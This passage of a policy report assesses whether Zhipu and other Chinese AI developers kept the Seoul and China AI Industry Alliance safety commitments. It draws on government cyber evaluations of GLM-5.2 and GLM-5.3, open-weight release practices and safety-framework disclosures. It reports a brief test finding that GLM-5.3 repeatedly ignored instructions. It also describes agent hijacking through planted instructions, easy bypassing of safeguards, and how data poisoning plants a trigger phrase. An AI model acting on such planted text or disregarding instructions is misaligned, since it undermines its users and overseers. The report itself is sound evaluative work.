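| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No score | About 32% (estimate) |

The model card for GLM-5.3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% on ExploitBench, so the company's figure and the government's are close.

CAISI then combined results from many tests into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model succeeds at a task half the time, a model with that lead succeeds about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus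 4.6 (February 2026), and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

CAISI put 30 openly malicious questions about hacking to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them and held up moderately well against publicly known ways of getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. Still, the large contrast with the 30 questions suggests that the model reacts more to how a request sounds than to what the request would produce.

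GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the finding shows how willing the model was to answer, not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI also tested resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent reads while working for a user. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

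The comparison of refusals needs some care. The American models ran with their developers' filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, because someone who downloads the weights would have none. CAISI did not test Zhipu's online service, which may block more requests.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technically trained non-specialist could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

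AISI also built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The network also had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into.

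AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. AISI also tested V4-Pro from DeepSeek, which has signed only the Alliance commitments. The model matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it was released.

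### Later tests of GLM-5.3

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of the same model by Irregular, a private company. GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks, solving three that required several steps and a change of approach after a first failure. Irregular then tested its successor, GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, the article reports. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

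Government testers also found a large increase in the model's cyber capability. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). According to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, again found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Testers in both countries agree with Zhipu's own model card on the direction and rough size of the change.

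### What the results show about each promise

Zhipu could again argue that its model was not frontier AI under the Seoul text, and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the leading American models supports this. If the red-teaming promise did apply, the results show that there was a severe threat to test for and that the model would help with it.

These findings cannot show whether Zhipu checked for the same skills. Its staff may have found them and judged them acceptable, since people who defend networks need them too. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, calls the defensive benefit overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital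 cannot. His objection is strong, but a company that considered the question and disagreed with him would not have broken its promise to red-team by doing so.

The model's resistance to hijacking is a good sign for the Alliance promise, because a business that lets an agent read its email needs that protection. CAISI's science and mathematics tests also cover general reasoning, and GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of one set of graduate-level science questions correctly. But neither government tested the model on patients' records, loan decisions, court cases or lessons, so a hospital will learn little from these tests about whether Zhipu kept Commitment II. The model's willingness to build attacks does not breach that commitment, because the commitment does not require testers to look for it.

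The government tests of GLM-5.2 came after the weights were public, so they can't count as testing before release under either text. CAISI published its findings on 17 July, a month after the release. By contrast, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, while the weights were still due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore dates from when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. Moonshot was not among the first signers of the Alliance text.

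CAISI's GLM-5.2 results could have informed Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.3. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider outside evaluations as appropriate, and these results had been public for four weeks when Zhipu announced the model and a short delay in publishing its weights.

### A test plan for each text

Suppose a signer is about to release a large model, first as an online service and later with open weights. To keep the Seoul promise, it could proceed as follows:

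1. While training is under way, list the severe threats to test for, including at least cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Set aside some of the testers' time for dangers that are not on the list.
2. Measure what the model can do with its outer filters switched off, and then measure what it refuses with them on.
3. Give outside testers the same access before release. For the open weights, count only safeguards that remain once a user has downloaded the model.
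4. Compare the results with the threshold and record the decision.

The outside test need not take long. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release. The computing is also cheap, at about $46 for one run of AISI's network attack with GLM-5.2, by AISI's estimate. Building the network and hiring people who can interpret the results cost far more, which is a good reason to use testers who already have both.

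A plan for Commitment II would look different:

1. Appoint red-teaming specialists and have them finish before the release.
2. Test understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and attack the model with methods like those in CAICT's benchmark.
3. Write a set of realistic cases for each of the five named fields with people who work in them. For healthcare, these might be prescriptions in which the model has to find a dangerous dose.
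4. Before a minor update, repeat a short version of all this. Repeat the whole of it when the model itself changes.

In the third step, a company that wants to be 95% sure its model gets fewer than 1% of doses wrong needs about 300 test cases with no errors. If the model answered only 50 cases, all correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 6%.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have promised to carry out both plans, which overlap mainly in their use of red-teaming. A company could carry out the Alliance plan thoroughly without ever asking its model about pathogens, or the Seoul plan without checking any prescriptions.

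### Signs that a test was nominal

Since neither text sets a minimum effort, a company can test a model badly and still call it red-teaming. Several things should make an outsider suspicious:

- The company announced a fixed release date before the tests began, or finished the report afterwards.
- Testers only asked questions, although the product is an agent that acts. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions and none of the attack-building tasks.
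- Testers saw the model only behind the company's filters, although the company was about to publish the weights.
- All the test items were public, so the model may have met them in training. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on a private test that CAISI wrote itself, CAISI found it well behind the older Opus 4.6.
- The report gives a pass or a certificate without the number of attempts or any failures.

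None of these proves bad faith. Companies fix release dates for many reasons, and a small company may not be able to afford a private test set. There is better evidence of a real test when the released model differs from the one testers received and a record shows which finding led to the change.

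## Protecting data and infrastructure, and releasing model weights

A model that passes every test can still do harm if someone corrupts its training data, breaks into the server it runs on, or copies it and strips out the safeguards. The Alliance commitments deal mainly with the first two risks, in Commitments III and IV, while the Seoul commitments deal with the third. Both sets of commitments become harder to apply when a company publishes a model's weights, as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done.

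### Training data and user data

In Commitment III of the China AI Industry Alliance pledge, signers promise to have a policy for protecting training data, and to detect data poisoning and deal with it promptly. They also promise to encrypt operational data, which is the data that passes through the model in use, such as customers' questions and files, and to restrict who can read it. The rule against unauthorised output also covers operational data that the model itself might reveal.

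Someone trying to poison training data might publish thousands of web pages that pair a rare phrase with bad advice, hoping that an AI company will collect them. A model trained on those pages could behave normally until someone types the phrase. CAICT recommends vetting each source before collecting data from it, cleaning the data, and training and supervising the people who label it. Commitment III adds to what a well-run IT department already does because, as CAICT observes, traditional data security rules often do not cover where training data came from or how it was cleaned.

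Poisoning is hard to detect because it takes only a small share of the training data, 1 to 5% in the Shanghai tests. If 1% of the documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it.

Companies therefore need automatic tools. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University and Ant Group, one of the signers, built one to detect contamination in a model's vocabulary, the list of words and word fragments from which it composes text. CAICT cites their finding that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models was contaminated. Ordinary junk on the web can cause such contamination without any attacker. Accidental contamination also defeats the clause's stated aim of accurate and reliable training data, although a signer might deny that it is a "data poisoning incident".

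Encryption protects operational data if someone copies the disk, and access controls keep out employees who have no reason to read it. Neither stops a model that can read every customer's files from repeating their contents to the wrong person. CAICT describes its own question-answering system, which stores documents with detailed permissions and answers each user using only the documents that user is allowed to see.

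### Servers and software

Commitment IV covers the hardware and software on which a company's AI systems run. To carry it out, a signer would:

1. list the machines and programs in use, and monitor them for faults and intrusions;
2. have specialists attack the systems in penetration tests, both on a regular schedule and when the systems change;
3. report the weaknesses they find and assess how serious each one is;
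4. write an emergency procedure that assigns responsibility to particular people, and improve it after each incident.

The clause on penetration tests does not specify who should receive the reports or expressly require anyone to repair the weaknesses. Any duty to repair them has to come from the more general promise to protect the systems. CAICT concedes that Chinese companies have no common procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing AI vulnerabilities, and that some risks keep spreading because companies assess them late or repair them incompletely. CAICT has set up a database where security firms and independent researchers can submit vulnerabilities they find.

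Some signers already check AI systems for security flaws. According to CAICT, iFlytek audits the code of its training platform, model interfaces and administration pages, and runs penetration tests on them. Tencent's Zhuque Lab has built a scanner that checks 30 kinds of AI component for known flaws. CAICT does not report how often the companies run these checks or how many weaknesses they find.

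### An open port in DeepSeek installations

A case in CAICT's report shows what Commitment IV covers and where its limits are. Citing a warning from China's national cybersecurity notification centre, CAICT writes that private installations of DeepSeek through Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own computer, left port 11434 open by default and did not check who was connecting. A port is a numbered channel through which a program accepts connections. An attacker who reached the port could take sensitive material, feed the system false information or knock the service offline.

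A signer with such an installation would have several chances to notice the open port. Its list of software should include Ollama and the port it uses. A penetration tester scanning from outside would get in without a password, and the company could then close the port to outsiders or require a login. If a stranger had already got in, the person responsible would disconnect the service and search the logs to find out what the intruder took. The company would then change its standard installation so that new servers start with the port closed.

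Suppose a hospital installs DeepSeek's model on its own server through Ollama. DeepSeek is among the seventeen first signers, but the hospital and Ollama are not. DeepSeek doesn't run the server, and Commitment IV most naturally reads as covering only a signer's own systems. CAICT's example of a weak software supply chain can therefore fall outside the commitment CAICT drafted.

Such installations are common in sensitive fields. CAICT recommends that finance, healthcare and education prioritize running models locally, and reports that most banks do so to protect their data. This keeps customers' files away from the AI company, but makes the bank responsible for finding its own open ports.

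### Model weights in the Seoul text

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies promise to invest in cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards" to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Paragraph III also gives this protection as an example of a mitigation. The promise still applies to a model that customers can use only online, because the company has not released its weights. The text has no clause on training data or customers' files.

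Defending against outside hackers takes much the same work as Commitment IV. An insider is harder to stop, because an engineer who works on the model has a valid password and a good reason to open the files. A company can limit who may copy the complete weights, require a second person's approval and monitor outgoing traffic. It can also limit the speed of outgoing traffic, which gives it time to notice a transfer because the files are so large. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, or about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, which would take about 33 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. This limit doesn't help if the engineer copies the weights to a disk and carries it out.

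Because the promise is to "invest", a theft alone does not break it, but spending nothing on protection against insider threats would, even if nothing were stolen.

Protecting a model's weights does not stop a rival from training its own model on the original's answers, a technique known as distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry suggested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Neither set of commitments mentions distillation.

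### Why the texts protect different things

The Seoul text concentrates on weights because a thief who has them can run a dangerous model without the filters and account checks that may be keeping it below its risk threshold. Stealing a customer's bank statement harms the customer but does not make the model more dangerous.

The Alliance text puts business customers' data first because it focuses on those customers. Theft of weights also matters less to a company that intends to publish them, but this only partly explains why the text omits such theft, since even that company may have weights it isn't ready to publish. Commitment IV protects those weights only incidentally. It covers systems used in "deployments", so it would help if the weights were on a server that customers use, but it may not apply to a machine used only for training.

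### What the texts require of an open release

In Commitment I, the Alliance signers promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The pledge does not define "appropriate", give an example or specify whether a company must ever keep its weights private. "Open-source initiatives" is also vague, so a company could argue that it means the open-source software it uses rather than the models it publishes.

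Even so, the clause places some limits on companies. Appropriate measures must depend on the danger, so a company would struggle to defend publishing an expert hacking model with no more care than a translation model. The measures must also apply to the open-source release, so a filter on the company's own website is not enough, because it doesn't affect downloaded copies. CAICT similarly writes in its 2026 report that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models because harm can arise anywhere along a complex chain of developers and users.

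DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul text, so this clause is their only specific promise about open releases. It matters for their models as well as Zhipu's. Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.3% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 78.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

A company that signed the Seoul commitments no longer has to guard a model's weights once it publishes them, but it must still apply its risk thresholds when deciding whether to publish. In that decision, it must consider foreseeable misuse, including by people who have removed the safeguards. If the remaining risk would reach a threshold, its promise not to deploy the model applies.

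The text doesn't define "deploy", so a company might object that publishing a model's weights doesn't count, since other people run the model. But that reading would exempt the only irreversible kind of release from the thresholds, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

The duty in paragraph V to keep checking safeguards and add new ones as needed is also harder to meet once a model's weights are published. A company can add a filter to an online model overnight, but it may have no way to fix the copies of a published model that others hold, even when it knows exactly what to fix. A Seoul signer therefore needs a larger margin of safety when it publishes weights than when it opens an online service.

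Zhipu's models show how large that margin may have to be. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to the model card, every improvement came from further training. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 tasks within a nominal two hours, and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Zhipu announced this result about two months after publishing GLM-5.2's weights, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have started from the same weights. Testing GLM-5.2 before release would have measured only what it could do at that point.

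### Measures before and after an open release

| Measure | When | What it can do | What it cannot do once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of training | Before | Give the model less knowledge to misuse | Stop a user from training the knowledge back in |
| Train the model to refuse | Before | Turn away casual misuse | Withstand retraining by a determined user |
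| Test the model with its safeguards removed | Before | Show roughly what an attacker will get | Predict what later training will add |
| Give defenders early access | Before | Let them find and repair flaws first | Help those who have not finished in time |
| Publish only a weaker model | Before | Keep the strongest skills on the company's servers | Stop others from improving the weaker model |
| Attach conditions to the licence | At release | Bind companies that obey the law | Restrain criminals |
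| Supply filters and safe default settings | At release or after | Help honest operators, for example by closing an open port | Stop anyone from switching them off |
| Filter requests and suspend accounts | After | Protect the company's own online service | Reach copies on other servers |
| Publish a corrected version | After | Protect operators who update | Replace the old copies |
| Take the files off the download site | After | Slow new downloads | Recall existing copies |
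| Repair the software a model could attack | Before and after | Protect against every copy of the model | Protect owners who do not install the repair |

Many of these measures depend on the user's cooperation, but they are still useful because most people who download a model are not criminals. CAICT describes how the Postal Savings Bank of China combined a list of sensitive words with a small retrained model to filter both input and output. A publisher that supplied such a filter with its weights would save smaller businesses the work of building one. CAICT also says that companies building on an open model often know little about its training data and can only add protections outside the model.

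A company that releases model weights gives up some safeguards, including the ability to enforce identity checks. According to CAICT, OpenAI requires developers to verify their organisation before they can use its most advanced models. A company that publishes weights can ask for a name at the download page, but it can't identify people who get the files from someone else.

The most useful measure in the table against a hostile user who already has the model is fixing flaws in the software it could attack. This works however the attacker has changed the weights, but defenders have to find the flaws first, and they can use the same model to help.

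### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In its launch post of 14 August 2026, quoted by traeai, Zhipu said that GLM-5.3's skills could help defenders find weaknesses earlier but also created "clear dual-use risks". It was "therefore taking a staged approach to release", starting with selected security partners and following with the weights two weeks later. The Chinese news site DoNews reported on launch day that Zhipu planned to complete a safety evaluation and harden the model in the meantime, to limit its potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. Zhipu's own subscribers and users of several outside coding platforms had access to the model from the first day.

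The technology site IT之家 reported that Zhipu released the weights of *GLM-5.3* on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the model's launch. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu executive, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Noze, an Italian technology company, dates the release to 25 August, but IT之家's report of Zhipu's announcement is better evidence.

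Zhipu said it had added several layers of protection. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* lists them as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards easily, so the added protections probably did little to limit what a determined attacker could do.

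The head start for defenders is easier to justify. Axios reported that on launch day Zhipu opened a website where it claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is a short time, though, because maintainers have to confirm each flaw and write a fix, and users then have to install it.

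Zhipu could also have trained the model differently. According to Axios, it had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The model card calls the resulting cyber capability "emergent", which suggests that nobody planned it. Both can be true if Zhipu meant to teach the model to find flaws and was surprised that it also learned to exploit them, but a company should expect such training to produce some skill at exploiting flaws.

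The licence's one lasting restriction is that some companies need to pass a Zhipu security review before commercial use. It covers companies that sell access to hosted models and, together with their affiliates, have revenue of more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. As Noze explains, Zhipu decides the scope and method of the review. The condition does not apply to finished products that have the model built in, or to businesses that pass requests on to someone else's server. The revenue threshold also exempts small hosting companies with anonymous customers, but not large cloud companies with big security departments. Large hosts reach more people, but the clause would also help a company that wanted to keep bigger competitors from selling its model.

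Zhipu also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. By 2 September users had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. The full model's card has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, and it lists 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Compression lets people run a model on cheaper hardware, so the size of the full model's files is less of a barrier to using it.

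Zhipu has a good case that the delay, partner tests, refusal training and licence together count as "appropriate" measures under the Alliance text. A critic would have to argue that measures aren't appropriate if an attacker can remove or ignore them after downloading the model, and the clause is too vague to settle the point. If GLM-5.3 counted as frontier AI, the Seoul text required Zhipu to protect the weights from theft during the two-week delay, since an early leak would have defeated the purpose of waiting, and to judge whether the risk would stay below its threshold after the weights were public.

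## What must be disclosed and what the companies have published

Outsiders can judge most of these promises only from what a company publishes. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, for instance, does not give the risk threshold needed to judge whether the company's two-week delay was long enough. Both the Seoul commitments and the Alliance pledge commit signatories to disclose certain information. These promises are the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the published document.

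### What a Seoul signer must publish

Each company that signed at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The framework has to focus on severe risks and show how the company carries out its commitments, so a page of general principles would not be enough. It should include the thresholds, the reasons for them and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one.

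Under paragraph VII, the company must also remain open about how it is carrying out paragraphs I to VI. It may withhold details that would increase risk, such as the exact prompts that get past its filters. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only where the harm of revealing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both exceptions apply to paragraph VII and not to the promise of a framework, so they might justify redacting a passage but not withholding the whole framework.

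The company should still share information it withholds from the public with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". Zhipu could do this by briefing Chinese regulators, and the public would know only if Zhipu or the regulators mentioned it.

Paragraph VIII commits a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking that it follows the framework. A company that admits no outsiders take part would be embarrassed but would still keep this commitment, which it breaks only by giving no answer. A company without a framework can report only on outsiders' part in assessing risks.

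### What an Alliance signer must disclose

Commitment V of the Alliance text covers information about the measures a company takes to govern safety and about each model, including what it can do, which fields it suits, and its limits and risks. Companies can disclose this information in model documents or service agreements.

The Alliance pledge's disclosure duty is much lighter than the Seoul one. It has no deadline and doesn't require thresholds or an account of the role outsiders play. But it applies to ordinary models as well as frontier ones and has no exception for trade secrets.

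How much a company has to disclose about a model's limits is open to argument. Suppose a signer sells a bank a model for processing loan applications and knows from its own tests that the model misreads one handwritten payslip in twenty. The commitment is to disclose the limits of the model in question, so the better reading is that the company should tell the bank about the payslips. The company could claim that it discloses a limit by warning in the service agreement that "the model may make mistakes", but that warning is true of every model and gives the bank nothing to act on.

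### The 43 disclosed practices

In July 2025, eighteen companies published 43 practices on a website for the Alliance commitments. According to CAICT, the practices relate to all six commitments and include the structure of safety teams, plans for managing risk, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Seventeen companies had signed the previous December, so at least one of the eighteen joined later.

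If each company had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been six entries per company, or 108 in total. The actual average was about 2.4 per company. One entry can cover several commitments, but a typical signer still can't have documented all six in any detail. CAICT calls the entries "typical practices" (典型实践), which means that the companies chose what to show. An example can show that a company has followed a practice in at least one case, but not that it does so for every model.

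CAICT's report gives the number of companies but doesn't name them or reproduce the entries, so it doesn't show what Zhipu or DeepSeek disclosed. It does describe the work of several other signers. CAICT doesn't link these descriptions to the 43 entries, but they are the same sort of material, and three of them show how well such material can prove that a company has kept a commitment.

China Mobile has issued company-wide internal guidelines on AI security risks. They cover risks to infrastructure, to the services the company provides and to the services it uses, and give advice on system architecture and security strategy. The guidelines are good evidence of risk management throughout development and deployment, which Commitment I requires, but not of the risk baseline or designated leader that it also requires.

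Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has set out compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. This comes closer to a baseline, because a compliance point is a minimum that a product has to meet. But Chinese law already covers most of these areas, so meeting the baseline may only mean obeying the law. When CAICT discusses frontier risks in the same passage, it cites OpenAI as its example of a company with defined risk levels and gives no Chinese example.

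Ant Group built what it calls a safety fence around Zhixiaobao, its personal finance assistant. The fence recognises forbidden content and users' intentions, analyses emotion and sorts questions by topic. This is an acceptable disclosure of governance measures under Commitment V, though it omits how often the filters fail. Ant's digital technology business reports accuracy above 98% on several test sets for another product, a detector of faked faces for the financial industry. A bank would still need to know the rate of false alarms. If one video call in a thousand is fake and the detector is wrong 2% of the time in both directions, it will raise about twenty false alarms for each fake it catches.

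Nobody had confirmed the 43 entries when CAICT wrote its report in January 2026. The report presents third-party testing or controlled trials as a future way to make sure that disclosures are true and the measures work.

### Zhipu's missing safety framework

The best evidence on Zhipu's Seoul promise comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys leading AI companies and has a panel of experts grade them. Zhipu, which appears in the index as Z.ai, is the only Chinese company that answered the 2026 survey. It also answered the summer 2025 survey, which included many of the same questions.

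| Question | Zhipu's answer, summer 2025 | Zhipu's answer, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published |
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten |
| Duty to report a model that exceeds the unacceptable-risk threshold | To the regulator only | To the regulator only |
| Areas in which it trained a model for dangerous tasks, as a test | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion, politics | Deception and autonomy |
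| Emergency measures in place, out of five listed | Four | Five |
| Plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control | Internal; its models were not at that level | Internal; the field is changing too fast |

A published framework does not normally become unpublished, so one of the two answers in the first row is probably wrong. The winter 2025 index contains the same contradiction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) repeats that Zhipu's framework is published. Another sheet from that edition, which compares the contents of the companies' frameworks, lists "No safety framework publicly found" for Zhipu.

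Zhipu's 2026 answer is more credible because it is an admission against the company's interest and matches what the institute found when it looked for the document. Elmgren and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that no Chinese signer had published a framework on severe risks. In its 2025 answer, Zhipu may have counted an internal policy or its disclosures under the Alliance commitments. An internal policy would not fit the survey question, which is about publication, and the Alliance disclosures are not a framework on severe risks.

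The word "yet" in Zhipu's 2026 answer comes from the survey's wording of the option and is not a promise from the company. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Two documents from later that year come closest to the missing framework, but both fall short. The model card for GLM-5.3 reports dangerous capabilities but sets no threshold. The framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, which Zhipu co-authored, has thresholds, but it is a proposal for developers in general. Zhipu could keep its promise with fairly little work by adopting that proposal under its own name, filling in the limits for its own models and saying who decides when a model reaches them. On the evidence so far, Zhipu had no published framework of its own in late 2026, well over a year after the deadline.

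The company might argue, as it could about GLM-5.3, that it has no frontier models and so has nothing to demonstrate. That argument is weaker as an excuse for not publishing, because the deadline applies to the organisations that signed, and the governments that invited Zhipu evidently regarded it as a frontier developer. A company that trails the leaders also needs to set thresholds before it catches up.

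### What Zhipu has disclosed instead

Despite this failure, the institute's panel credited Zhipu with more transparency than its Chinese peers, useful arrangements for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. The survey's five emergency measures include returning every user to an earlier model within twelve hours, restricting a model's abilities quickly and having a named person in charge of incidents. By 2026 Zhipu had added one more of the five, a full live drill. Its answers are relevant to paragraph VI, which covers responsibilities and resources, and to the emergency procedures in the Alliance text. But the institute cannot verify them and has to assume that companies tell the truth.

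In summer 2025 Zhipu declined to describe its safety teams because the matter was confidential. By the winter edition it had named three teams with a combined technical staff of 20 to 30, although it still preferred not to describe their work. In 2026 it described one centre, with more than ten technical staff, that works on immediate product safety such as filters and resistance to attacks on the model's safeguards. The lower number doesn't prove that the staff shrank, because Zhipu may have counted different groups. But the later disclosures show that the figures were never so sensitive that revealing them would do disproportionate harm, so the 2025 refusal was hard to justify under paragraph VII's exception for commercial secrets.

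Zhipu's policy of notifying the regulator fits the duty to share fuller information with trusted actors. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify anyone. But the survey question concerns models that exceed the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. If Zhipu has no such threshold, its policy can never take effect. If it has one, paragraph II calls for it to explain where the limit lies, which it has not done publicly.

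The change in testing may matter most. A company that trains its own model to carry out dangerous tasks learns what an attacker could achieve with downloaded weights. Zhipu reported doing this in five areas in 2025, including cyberattacks, but in the spring of 2026 it reported only one area, deception and autonomy. A few months later, the cyber skills of GLM-5.3 surprised the company. The test it no longer reported was the kind most likely to have revealed those skills in advance, although the 2026 answers concern an earlier model and Zhipu may have tested later ones differently.

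Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is also the only company head in the index who signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. None of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. The ban would restrict Zhipu far more than the Seoul text does, but signing the statement does not disclose how the company tests its next model.

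### How the other Seoul signers compare

The 2026 index covers seven companies that signed in Seoul. It grades each company's safety framework. A company without a framework can get some credit for other evidence.

| Company | Framework published | Implementation, according to the index | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Substantial | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | In progress | C+ |
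| Google DeepMind | Yes | In progress | C |
| Meta | Yes | Substantial | C- |
| xAI | Yes | In progress | D |
| Zhipu | No | None to assess | D- |
| Mistral | No | None to assess | F |

Mistral, a French company, hasn't published a framework either, although France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. The breach is therefore not limited to Zhipu or to Chinese companies. Zhipu's slightly better grade reflects its dedicated safety team. xAI did publish a framework but scored only one step higher than Zhipu, because the panel found that nobody at xAI clearly has the authority to act on its thresholds.

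The index leaves out MiniMax and 01.AI, the two Chinese companies that joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025. Read literally, the text gave them three days to publish a framework. It would be fair to allow them longer, but not until late 2026. The December 2025 survey of common elements by METR, an American research group, found policies from twelve of the twenty signers, none of them from a Chinese company.

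Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will stick to it. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry. One of the panel's reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks generally.

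These retreats weaken the argument that frameworks restrain companies, but they are also another reason to publish them. Critics could compare Anthropic's old and new texts and object to the change. If Zhipu relaxed an internal threshold in the same month, only its own staff would know.

Western companies have also gone further in sharing information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange details of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The index records no such arrangement for Zhipu. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had used the agreement, but it did not say which companies had shared what, so the public knows little more about this exchange than about Zhipu's contacts with Chinese regulators.

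The grades warrant some caution because the institute has strong views of its own, and support for the superintelligence statement is one of the index's 37 indicators. Seven reviewers assigned the grades without fixed weights, using evidence that came mostly from the companies themselves. The index is much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a framework exists than on how good it is.

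### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign in 2025?

DeepSeek signed the Alliance commitments but not the Seoul ones, so it never promised to publish a safety framework. The dispute about DeepSeek concerns CnAISDA's 2025 framework. Elmgren and colleagues described a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was absent. Its absence suggests that the company was backing away from its promises just as its models became important.

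A reader of AI Frontiers, which published the article, called this highly misleading. The reader said the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet signed because it set out future tasks. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The text does not support calling it a work plan. In the bilingual version on Secrss, a Chinese information security website, the members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" the commitments and describe them as "our code of conduct". The clauses set out continuing duties, nearly all of them the same as in 2024, whereas a work plan would normally list tasks with dates and people responsible. It is also wrong to attribute this text to AIIA, which published the 2024 version. CnAISDA's members launched this one under CAICT's leadership.

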